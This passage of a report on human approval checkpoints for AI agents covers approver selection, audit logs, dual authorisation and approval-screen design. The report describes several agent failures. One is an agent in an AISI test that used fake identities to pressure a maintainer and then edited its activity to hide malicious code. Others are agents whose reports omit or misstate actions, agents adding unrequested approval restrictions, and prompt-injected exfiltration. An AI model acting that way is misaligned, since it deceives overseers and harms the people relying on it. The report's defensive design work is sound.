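The Human Approval and Presence Specification, or HAPS, covers much of the binding step. iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, published it as an experiment in September 2026. Under HAPS, the system pauses the action, shows the person exactly what the agent would do, obtains proof that a human is present and approves, and verifies that proof before the action proceeds. Each organisation decides which actions need approval and what evidence to accept. The reference implementation is only partial.

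Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation* reports on a more complete product built on the specification. A policy service from Cerbos reviews the agent's actions. When an action needs proof of approval, the policy service calls iProov's service, which obtains the proof with a face check. iProov has invited independent implementations, which would show how well HAPS works without iProov's own product.

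On 28 October 2026 Oracle announced that its cloud identity service can use biometrics to verify the identity and presence of a person approving a sensitive action, such as releasing a payment or changing access permissions. Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing* describes this as a plan and notes that applications must still connect the result to the requested operation and enforce permissions. Oracle's service could confirm that the storage lead was present at 14:21, but the storage lead's company would need its own software to tie that confirmation to the three volumes.

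### Executing the action once

An approval should work only once, even when the network fails. The access-request system that Biometric Update describes accepts each confirmation once and returns a tracking number. If the reply gets lost and the same caller resends the same request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

Pan and Hou use an idempotency key, a value that lets software recognise a repeated call. Their system calculates the key from selected parameters, stores it for 24 hours by default, and returns the first result if the call arrives again in that time. This works well for ordinary retries, but a held payment needs protection that doesn't expire after a day. Two different payments could also have the same selected parameters, and the system would then treat the second as a repeat. Using the request identifier as the key avoids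 both problems, provided that the executor never deletes it from its list. If the bank or cloud provider accepts such keys, the executor should send the identifier with the call so that the provider can also recognise a repeat.

An action can also fail halfway. If the provider deletes two volumes and then stops responding, the executor should record a result for each volume. It may retry the third while the approval is valid, because the storage lead approved that deletion, but it must not resend the whole list without checking which volumes have already been deleted.

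### Keeping the roles separate

These protections fail if the agent can act as the approver or change the system that checks the approval. Surapani and colleagues treat the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools as separate parties, each with its own authority. For a hold, this means the agent needs its own identity. If it works under the storage lead's account, the checkpoint can't distinguish whoever requested the deletion from the person who is supposed to decide.

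| Part of the hold | Who may change it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on which actions to hold | Authorised staff, after review | Read them, if useful |
| Approver list and public keys | Identity administrators | Nothing |
| Held request | Nobody, once the checkpoint has saved it | Submit, check its status, withdraw |
| Decision | The named approver or deputy | Read the result |
| Storage credentials | Administrators of the executor | Nothing |
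| Audit record | The checkpoint and executor, which only add entries | Nothing |

The same limits apply to every sub-agent and service account that the agent can use. Otherwise, the agent could approve its own request through another account. Under Ganesan's design, an agent can pass a sub-agent only a subset of its own permissions, so authority shrinks with each delegation. Joshi warns that an agent might schedule a sub-agent with a more permissive mode. The checkpoint should take the mode from the company's rules and ignore any mode the calling agent requests.

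An agent may also be able to change the hold indirectly. For example, a storage agent without permission to edit the approval rules may still be able to merge code into the repository that contains them, and its changes would take effect at the next deployment. The company should trace how each part of the hold can be changed, including through deployment tools and account recovery, and remove the agent's access at every step.

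The only change an agent can safely make to its own request is to withdraw it, because then the action doesn't run. To use different arguments, the agent has to submit a new request.

### When part of the system fails

A hold should keep blocking the action when part of the hold fails. Uchibeke's specification denies a tool call if the authorisation service is unavailable. Operators can choose to let calls through during development or migration, but the log records that choice. For held actions, a company should disable this option in production, because an outage would otherwise remove the protection without anyone deciding to.

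The same principle applies to less obvious failures. If the executor can't read the approver list, it can't verify who signed, so it shouldn't act. If the audit record is unavailable, the executor should wait until it can write an entry. If a notification fails to arrive, the request stays held until it expires, but the system should alert someone well before then. Developers should also check what their framework does when a hook crashes or times out, because some software may allow any action that the hook doesn't explicitly block.

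A checkpoint that stays closed during an outage can block an action that the company needs urgently. The company can provide an emergency route in which an authorised employee performs the action with their own credentials. The agent should have no access to this route, and each use should create a record for later review.

### Restarts

After software crashes, it may be unclear whether its last action took place. Joshi's rule is to write any action with side effects to the log before it starts. After a restart, every action needs a recorded result or a note that the outcome is unknown and someone should check before repeating it. If the executor crashes just after marking the storage request as used, it should query the provider for the volumes that still exist. For a payment, it should check with the bank before sending the payment again.

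Joshi's software treats an entry as written once it has reached the operating system. This protects the entry if the program crashes but may not protect it if the power fails. A checkpoint for irreversible actions should wait until the entry has reached permanent storage.

An open request can also get a false answer during a restart. Joshi describes a program that sent "cancel" as it shut down, and the software treated this as a person's refusal. The catalogue leaves open whether requests should survive a restart. Requests that hold an action should survive one, because they are stored outside the agent and may have to wait for hours. A restarted agent should look up its pending requests before submitting new ones.

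### Stops and withdrawn requests

Stopping an agent is different from restarting it. When a person deliberately stops a task, Joshi's rules require the software to start no new tools and withdraw all of that task's open approval requests. The software must then reject any late answer from the approver. It should also tell the model that the request was withdrawn, not refused. Otherwise the model might later tell someone that the storage lead had forbidden the deletion.

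Suppose a colleague stops the storage agent at 14:20, and the storage lead approves the request at 14:30 from a page opened at 14:10. The page still shows an approve button, but the checkpoint has marked the request as withdrawn and rejects the approval. A stop should also cancel an approved request that the executor has not begun. The executor locks the request before checking its state, so a stop and a release can't both succeed.

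A stop may come too late once an action has started. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of Crewroom, a desktop agent program that Joshi wrote. The program immediately reported that the command had aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials. The checkpoint should therefore report that someone requested a stop, then check what the executor did.

These rules can be hard to implement. Joshi assessed Crewroom against a 30-item checklist. It passed 11 items and failed 14, including the handling of stops, and five remained untested. One developer testing one program can't show how common such faults are, but the results suggest that a company should test its own restarts and stops even if the design looks sound.

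### Writing the record

The record should let someone reconstruct the decision without relying on the agent's account. For each action, Zhao and colleagues log the caller, the permission used, digests of the input and output, the policy version, and the result. Tsipursky adds who decided and which version of the request that person saw. Tsipursky also advises against automatically keeping raw biometric images, which an investigator is unlikely to need once the system has recorded the outcome of the check.

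The entries for the altered storage request might look like this, again with invented details:

```
14:00:04  held      request r-4821, agent storage-tidy, rules v37
                    vol-101, vol-102, vol-103, digest 6c1e...
14:21:10  approved  storage lead, passkey with user verification
                    digest 6c1e..., valid until 14:36:10
14:21:12  blocked   signature mismatch, stored digest now e25d...
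                    nothing deleted
```

The company can tell from the last entry that someone or something changed the request within two seconds of the approval. HARP defines separate error codes for a digest mismatch, an expired request and a repeated use. This helps an investigator, because a mismatch needs an explanation, while an expired request may only mean that the storage lead was busy.

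The agent must not be able to rewrite these entries. In Ganesan's design, a component outside the agent signs each entry with a key that it uses for nothing else. Each entry also includes a digest of the one before it, so changing or removing an earlier entry breaks the chain. Someone could still delete the latest entries and leave a valid but shorter chain. To expose this, the system sends the newest digest to each service it contacts, so that those services hold independent copies. An administrator can still stop the recording, but this leaves a gap that others can detect.

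A similar idea is appearing in payments. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes a framework from Mastercard and Google that combines the customer's verified identity, their instructions to an agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The record of a held deletion must likewise link the person, what they approved and what the executor did. It should also include refusals, withdrawals and expiries.

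## Naming the person who decides

A log entry showing that the storage lead approved a deletion is useful only if the storage lead was the right person to ask. The company has to decide beforehand who that person is, because software can check who signed a request but can't decide who should sign it.

### Who receives the request

A company can send a held request to a named individual, to whoever is on duty in a role, to a shared queue, or to any colleague who is free.

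| Request goes to | Who in fact reads it | Who can refuse | Who answers for it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named individual | That person, or the deputy | That person, with authority agreed in advance | That person for the decision, the company for the conditions they worked in |
| A role on a rota | Whoever is on duty | The person on duty, who may be junior or new to the system | The person on duty, if the log records a name and not just the role |
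| A shared queue | Whoever has time, or nobody | Any member, though another member may then approve the same request | Whoever clicked, while the rest assumed someone else was checking |
| Any available colleague | The person the requester picks | The colleague, who may be doing a favour | Often unclear |

A requester who can pick the approver can pick the most lenient one. A rota works better, and a service that runs all night may need one. When the software stores a request, it should replace the role with the name of the person on duty. If that person's shift ends before they decide, the request should pass to the next person by name, and the log should show the handover.

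Some products already send requests to individuals. *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security software company Arcjet, describes a service that sends each held action to the named owner of the AI system that attempted it. If the owner leaves the team, the system appears on a list of systems without owners, so the company can appoint someone before requests pile up. This list is worth copying because any record of approvers goes out of date as people change jobs.

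Arcjet chooses the agent's owner, who knows what the agent is for. For a hold, the owner of the system that the action would change is usually a better choice. The storage agent's owner may not know what is on the three volumes, and may also be the person who told the agent to delete old data.

### What makes someone fit to decide

An approver needs authority over the affected system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes a rule of thumb that users should not give an agent greater permissions than their own. The same limit makes sense for approvals, so nobody should approve an action that they would not be allowed to carry out themselves. For example, the storage lead may approve deleting abandoned volumes, but not a disk that the billing service is using.

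The approver also has to know enough to judge the action. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, divided its IT support agent's work. For about 30% of tickets, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and a qualified engineer must sign off the fix before anything runs. The agent is not allowed to handle another 10%, including production deployments and security changes. Dayos sorted the tickets partly by whether a human could realistically review each step. If a company can't find anyone able to judge an action, the action belongs under "never allow", because a hold would add little more than a signature.

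Approvers need time as well. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times. Senior engineers are probably more likely to notice a bad change, but the rule sends everyone else's work to a small group. Arcjet warns that a queue nobody has time to clear is worse than no gate, because it produces evidence of reviews that never happened. A budget of four requests a day applies to each person, so a storage lead who also approves network changes still gets only four in total.

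Finally, the approver must not lose anything by refusing. A storage lead whose bonus depends on a smaller storage bill has a reason to approve deletions, and so does one whose manager is waiting for the result. In the storage example, a manager who complains about the $200 delay from a needless refusal makes a $400,000 mistake more likely. The form can also encourage approval, for example by requiring a written reason only for a refusal. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's rationale for every decision, and requiring one sentence for both approvals and refusals would remove the difference.

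### Keeping the requester from approving

*Separation of duties* means dividing a task so that no one person can complete a harmful transaction alone. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists it as control AC-5, which requires organisations to identify which duties need separating and to set people's access rights accordingly. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* applies the idea to finance agents and argues that no one should be able to request, approve and execute a payment.

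An agent makes it easy to satisfy this rule only on paper. The log shows two parties, because the agent submits the request and a human approves it. But if the person who set the task is also the sole approver, one mistaken belief can affect both the instruction and the approval, and the approver also wants the job finished. Someone who thinks all three volumes are abandoned will write an instruction that assumes so, then find nothing odd in a request that assumes the same.

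GitHub, the code-hosting service, offers a version of this separation for software deployments. A project can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and a deployment waits until one of them approves it. A second setting prevents whoever started the deployment from approving it. Listing a team works like a shared queue, because any member can approve. If an agent starts the deployment under its own account, the second setting blocks the agent's account, but the person who gave the agent its task may still be able to approve.

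A hold should record who gave the agent each task and should not let that person be the only approver. If the agent runs on a schedule, that person is whoever last changed its instructions. In a small firm, the only engineer who understands the storage may also run the agent. That engineer can explain a deletion request to a colleague, who then decides. The colleague will know less about storage, but explaining the request gives the engineer a chance to notice a mistake.

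### When to require two people

A second approver must agree as well as the first before the action can go ahead, whereas a deputy stands in for the first approver. NIST calls agreement by two people *dual authorization*. Under control AC-3(2), organisations list the actions that need two authorised people, and CP-9(7) applies the same requirement to deleting backups. In its discussion of CP-9(7), NIST expects both people to have the expertise to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policy.

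Zof AI, a software vendor, recommends one approver for changes to critical systems and several for payments, regulated data, login systems and irreversible operations. Requiring two people for every irreversible action would take a lot of attention, since even a small deletion may be impossible to undo. A narrower rule would require two people when an error could threaten the business, when the action destroys the means of recovery, or when it affects systems with different owners. Changes to the hold's rules should also require two people, because a single bad rule can release many actions. Arcjet can require a second approver for such changes.

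How much the second person adds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. If each misses a bad request with probability q, then:

```
chance that both miss = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

r = correlation between their misses
    (0 = independent, 1 = always miss the same requests)
```

For the storage deletion, one approver who catches 60% of bad requests (q = 0.4) prevents $1,200 of the $2,000 expected loss. The table shows what a second, equally careful approver adds.

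| Relation between the two | Bad requests caught | Extra loss averted by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | 84% | $480 |
| Partly overlapping (r = 0.5) | 72% | $240 |
| Identical (r = 1) | 60% | $0 |

If the second review costs $30 of someone's time and $100 in extra delay, it is worth the cost as long as r is below about 0.73. For two storage engineers who read the same summary, r could easily be higher, because neither would see any mention of billing and both would probably approve. A reviewer from another team, who knows different things and checks different records, is more useful than a second expert in the same field.

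The formula also assumes that each person stays as careful as they would be alone, but people may relax when they know someone else is checking. If each then catches only 40%, two independent approvers catch 64%, hardly more than one careful person. To limit this effect, the software can ask both at the same time and hide each answer until both have replied. Neither should report to the other. The executor then checks that the same request has valid signatures from two different people.

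Requiring a second person also slows acceptable work. If each approver has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, and their availability is unrelated, the chance that both do is 64%. Asking them one after the other takes even longer. A second approver also increases wrong refusals. If two approvers each independently blocked necessary actions at the 6% rate in Yan's experiment, together they would block nearly 12%. NIST warns about using dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response, and suggests rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder.

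### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to individuals with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

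An agent that tidies storage would not normally count as high-risk under the Act, which doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The Act's closest rule to a two-person hold covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration and border work.

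In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, worked with financial companies to publish Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework written specifically for agents in finance. Fintech News Singapore describes a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on, which can approve an action, reject it, send it for human review, or allow it but flag it for monitoring. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists five factors behind that choice: reversibility, the sum involved, harm to customers, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the action is unusual. Boksic, who works for a company that sells monitoring software, also quotes SAFR's criticism that escalation is currently "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" with no deadline and no audit record.

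Lawyers disagree about how seriously to take SAFR. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it anyway, because earlier MAS frameworks also started as voluntary guidance. It also compares the checkpoint to "four-eyes" approval, the banking practice of having two people check a transaction, except that coded rules replace one of the people. The comparison is imperfect because code can check a payment against a limit, but a second person may know something that nobody wrote into the rules.

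In its October 2026 guidance for banks, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from major economies, recommended clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports that the FSB also dropped its draft advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", noting that agents do not reason like humans. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the guidance contains 12 practices, starting with the duties of the board and senior management. Even with triggers in place, a bank still has to choose someone who can judge the agent's requests.

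### The approver as the person to blame

Naming an approver also gives the company someone to blame. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, she argued, a human in a complex automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. The column in The Straits Times that quotes her paper adds that blaming the last person to decide may be unfair if the system worked too fast for them or encouraged them to trust it. It cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

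A serious objection to a hold is that a company could buy an agent it doesn't understand, put the storage lead's name in a configuration file and consider the risk dealt with. After an accident, the tamper-resistant log would prove that the storage lead approved the action. The company might then be less likely to fix the agent, because it would already have someone to blame.

Removing the name would not help much, because then nobody would have a clear duty to read the request. It is better to assign responsibility only where control exists, as Jarmak (2026) advises in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the action remains possible even after a rejection. A storage lead who cannot stop the deletion should not be blamed for it.

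Even with an effective gate, the storage lead controls only part of what can go wrong. The engineer who set the task is responsible for the instruction, and the agent's owner is responsible for deploying an agent whose summaries leave out important facts. Management is responsible for the rules, the approver's workload and the choice of approver. The storage lead is responsible for judging the information in the request and for asking when something looks wrong. If the approval page showed billing attached to a volume and the storage lead approved anyway, that was the storage lead's mistake, but most of the fault lies with whoever designed the page if it contained only the agent's summary.

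The company should write this division down and get the approver's agreement to it before the first request. It should also let approvers hand back a category of requests they find they can't judge. An investigation can start from a saved copy of what the approver saw.

These measures divide blame more fairly inside the company, but a court or a customer does not have to accept that division. IMDA says that both the organisation deploying an agent and the humans overseeing it remain accountable for its actions. It recommends auditing whether human approvals are effective, which puts some of the burden of proof on the organisation. An approver who regularly misses bad requests may have too many requests to review, and an audit can reveal this before an accident happens.

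### Choosing for the storage request

Suppose an engineer on the storage team wrote the agent's instructions. The storage lead is then a suitable approver because they have authority over the storage account, know how teams use it, and had no part in setting the task. If the storage lead had written the instructions, someone else would also have to approve the deletion.

The deputy has to meet the same conditions as the storage lead, since a request that passes to them is just as dangerous. The engineer should be ruled out because they set the task, even though they would be the most convenient choice, with the same knowledge and probably sitting nearby. The company instead names the platform operations lead, who manages the servers that use the storage and is also allowed to delete volumes. The storage lead and the deputy should avoid taking leave at the same time.

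The company should also ask the billing owner, but only about the volume that billing uses. The storage lead has no authority to give up that volume and lacks the billing owner's knowledge of whether the service can do without it. Asking the billing owner about every deletion would waste their attention on volumes that billing doesn't use.

The checkpoint can apply this rule automatically by looking up which services have each volume attached and adding their owners as required approvers before it sends the request. The storage lead and the billing owner receive the request at the same time. If the billing owner refuses, the agent can't delete any of the three volumes under that request, but it can submit a new request for the two idle volumes. The new request needs only the storage lead's approval. If a service has no recorded owner, the request should stay blocked until the company finds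 one.

The lookup can still miss a dependency. If billing reads the volume through another server, the records would show only that server. The server's owner would then receive the request and might know about billing. If the records show nothing, the request goes only to the storage lead, who has to judge from the rest of the page.

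## What the approver needs to be shown

Even a well-chosen approver can only judge what is in front of them. The storage agent might write its request like this:

```
storage-tidy requests approval

I found three unused volumes (2.4 TB) from a customer who has left. Deleting them will reduce our storage costs, and it is safe because we have a recent backup.

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

Most of this is true, but the billing service is still using one of the volumes. The request contains nothing that would help the storage lead find that out, not even the identifiers needed to look up the volumes.

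### Why the raw command is not enough

Many coding agents show the user the exact command they want to run. This is more precise than a summary but can be just as hard to judge. Of the 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 involved uninformative approvals, in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one example, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a long line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched for the result. A short command can hide even more. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script.

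The 31 reports show that a person can read a prompt, approve it and still not know what they have allowed. They don't show how often prompts mislead people, because users and researchers chose what to report, and only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Mistaken approvals can do serious harm. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover.

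The same researchers built a filesystem that runs an agent's command but keeps the changes separate from the real files. The user sees which files the command added, changed, deleted or renamed before deciding whether to keep the changes, so nobody has to predict the command's effect. This works for files, but a cloud provider usually can't do a trial run of deleting a volume. For that kind of action, the checkpoint has to work out the effect from records.

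### What to include

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the evidence a firm should produce to show that human approval of an agent's actions is effective, including whether the approver saw the resource and the consequence. If approvals are only a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than its configuration suggests.

A held request should have nine fields:

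| Field | Why the approver needs it | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and target | "Old volumes" may cover more than the approver expects | The stored request |
| Present state | The target may not be what the agent thinks it is | The system that the action would change |
| Effect in plain words | Few people can work out the consequences from identifiers | Fixed rules applied to the action and the state |
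| Whether anyone can undo it, and how | The approver needs to be surer about a permanent action | The provider and the backup system |
| Original instruction, word for word | The agent may have misunderstood or changed it | The record of the task |
| Evidence | The approver can check a claim without trusting whoever made it | Links to the original records |
| What is unknown | A missing fact can otherwise look like good news | Checks that failed or that nobody has built |
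| Deadline | The approver can see whether there is time to investigate | The stored request |
| What happens on refusal | People may approve because they fear that refusing will break something | The company's rules |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a shorter list with a plain summary, the agent's reasons, a notice of what happens if nobody answers, and a coloured marker for reversibility. The marker is green for actions that are easy to undo, yellow for harder ones and red for irreversible ones. A colour is quick to read, but it doesn't show that restoring the backup would lose a day of billing data, which is what the storage lead most needs to know. The request should include the recovery method and what would still be missing afterwards.

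The approver needs to see the original instruction quoted word for word, because agents can change instructions when they summarise them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the summaries that agents write to hand over unfinished work. Some contained restrictions that neither the rules nor the user's request supported. In 46 of the 64 restrictions that the researchers traced, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action to approval, often as a guess. A vague line in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval", seems to have encouraged this. When the researchers replaced it with a more exact sentence, the number of runs in which agents asked for unnecessary approval fell from 278 to 112.

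Those agents had become too cautious, which wastes time but doesn't delete anything. Becoming too permissive would be more dangerous. If an agent shortens "volumes abandoned by customers who have left" to "volumes of customers who have left", the instruction also covers the volume that billing uses. An approver who sees the original words, with their author and date, can notice the difference.

The refusal field shows the approver that saying no is an ordinary outcome. In the storage example, keeping the three volumes costs perhaps $200 a month, while a wrong deletion costs $400,000. The monthly figure alone may be enough to show the storage lead that there is no hurry.

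### The same request, written by the system

Here is the deletion again, as the checkpoint should present it when the storage lead opens the page at 14:10. All details are invented.

```
DELETE 3 VOLUMES                    request r-4821, held at 14:00

Effect        Erases 2.4 TB. The billing service loses vol-103,
              which it is using now.

Action        delete_volume  vol-101, vol-102, vol-103
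              account: production storage

State         vol-101  1.1 TB  no service  last write 41 days ago
at 14:10      vol-102  0.9 TB  no service  last write 41 days ago
              vol-103  0.4 TB  BILLING     last write 14:09 today

Undo          The provider offers no way to undo this. Staff can
              restore the backup from Monday 12:00, but billing
              would lose everything it has written to vol-103
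              since then.

Instruction   "Remove volumes abandoned by customers who have left."
              Storage engineer, 3 March

Unknown       Whether anything reads the volumes through another server
              Whether the customer's contract requires us to keep the data

Evidence      [volume records]  [backup record]  [task record]

If refused    All three volumes stay, at about $200 a month.
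Answer by     18:00 today. After that, the request closes and the
              volumes stay.
Also needed   Approval from the billing owner, because of vol-103

WRITTEN BY THE AGENT, NOT CHECKED
              "I found three unused volumes (2.4 TB) from a customer
              who has left. We have a recent backup, so this is safe."
```

The billing service appears in the "Effect" entry at the top, where even a hurried reader should see it. It appears again under "State", where a write from one minute earlier is evidence that the volume is in use, and under "Undo", because a restore would not bring everything back. The storage lead can also compare the word "abandoned" in the instruction with the state of vol-103 and see that the request goes beyond what the engineer asked for.

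The checkpoint can write all of this with fixed rules, without a language model. It already looks up which services have each volume attached so that it can add their owners as approvers, and a rule can put the names of those services into the effect line. These rules take work to write for each type of action, but a company that holds only a few types won't need many.

The software should read the state again when the approver opens the page, and show when it did so. If anything has changed since the agent made the request, the page should highlight the change, because the approver may have seen the earlier version in the notification. The executor's check just before deletion covers changes made after approval.

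The layout matters most when a request is large. If the agent asks to delete 300 volumes and the billing system uses one of them, a list in numerical order might put that volume on the sixth screen. The page should start with the volumes that differ from the rest, such as those in use or without a backup, and then give the number and total size of the others. On a phone, the effect of the action should be visible without scrolling. Using the same order for every request also helps the approver learn where to look.

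The approval page should show any fact that could change the decision and link to the supporting records. *HANSEL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking the work of web agents, cites evidence that extra explanations can slow people down without making their decisions more accurate. It also notes that complete logs overwhelm readers because they include every abandoned search and failed click.

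### Labelling the agent's account

The page keeps the agent's own text because only that text explains why the agent chose these three volumes. The storage lead can also compare it with the system's facts. If the agent calls vol-103 unused while billing is writing to it, the storage lead has a reason to check how the agent identified the other two.

The text needs a label because nobody has verified it, though it may well sound verified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their action logs, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is unavoidable, because a summary has to be selective and much of what an agent does is trivial. But reports from sessions that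 later needed human correction were no less complete than the others, so a reader could not have identified those sessions by the amount of detail. Also, the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan.

These were reports on finished work, and a request for approval might be more careful about the one action it concerns. Still, an agent often doesn't know that something is wrong. In the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file. Asking the agent to be more honest would not fix the 68%, because an agent can't disclose a mistake it hasn't noticed.

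The label should sit directly above the agent's words, in the same place on every page. The software should display those words as plain text and limit their length. Otherwise, an agent (or an attacker who has planted text in something the agent read) could imitate a system field with a line such as "VERIFIED: no services attached".

### Evidence that the agent can't write

A fact is independent of the agent only if the agent could not have created or edited its source. Suppose the storage agent can change the tags on volumes, the short labels that staff use to record owners and purposes. A tag that reads "owner: none" is no better evidence than the agent's own statement, even if the checkpoint reads it directly from the storage provider. The provider's record of which server the volume is attached to is better evidence, if the agent cannot detach volumes.

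Support from other people may not be independent either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed an extreme case in 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent in a cybersecurity test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

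AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and disabled the model developer's cyber-misuse filters, so the test does not represent ordinary use. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and most of those actions came from a single sustained effort. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier. An approver in the maintainer's position might take several friendly comments from different accounts as evidence that others had reviewed the change. A request page should therefore count only endorsements from people the company has identified and leave out comments from accounts an agent could have opened.

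Links to sources may make checking easier. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that links each piece of an agent's behaviour to the original messages, code or tool results. In one benchmark example, which is close to the storage case, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting saved data that the user needs to keep. In most settings, the method helped eight language models, acting as monitors, identify decisions that a user should verify and locate the evidence. The monitors were software, so human approvers may benefit less, particularly if they don't open the links.

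### A comparison of four approval screens

The most direct evidence about what to show an approver comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Its main example is an agent that is allowed to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

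The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20, each with a different approval screen. Every volunteer decided on 12 requests, which made 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmless and half broke a restriction set by the user. The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of requests deserving refusal that volunteers approved.

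| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Extra information accounts for 22.5 points of the 30.8-point difference between the first screen and the last. The fourth screen added no facts to those on the third, but it connected them in a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This statement was directly above the buttons. The screen left out that the transfer broke the user's restriction, so the volunteers still had to make that judgement.

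The benefit of this last step is uncertain. People approved 29 of 120 bad requests with the fourth screen and 39 with the third. Only 20 people used each screen, so a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could produce a gap of that size. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the effect probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a small harm. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

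The fuller screens also had drawbacks. Volunteers refused more of the harmless requests and took about twice as long with the fourth screen as with the first. They also rated the work as more demanding, at 43 points on a standard workload scale compared with 27. Seventeen extra seconds hardly matter for a decision about 2.4 TB of data, but they would matter for a coding agent that asks about every command.

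### Bad requests are usually rare

Half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, so the volunteers had much more reason to be suspicious than the storage lead does. If 0.5% of requests are wrong and four arrive each working day, a wrong one turns up about once every 50 working days. After weeks of acceptable requests, the storage lead may stop reading closely, however good the page is. Hossain and colleagues expect this kind of habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Most of Anthropic's testers let through the single dangerous command they met among ordinary ones, although their task and screens were different.

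In practice, approvers may therefore refuse fewer bad requests than the rates in the table suggest. They may also refuse fewer harmless ones, because people who expect fewer attacks will probably refuse less.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the experiment's rates applied to 1,000 storage requests, of which five are wrong:

| | Short description | Combined effect stated |
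|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions approved | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Acceptable deletions refused | 83 | 141 |

At the invented prices used earlier, preventing about 1.5 wrong deletions saves roughly $600,000, while 58 more needless refusals cost about $12,000. Even if the fuller page prevented only a twentieth as many errors with real approvers, it would still be worth using for this deletion. It would not be worth using for an action that could lose at most a few hundred dollars.

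### When the page itself is wrong

A clear statement of the effect creates a new risk, because people may believe it when it is false. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this next.

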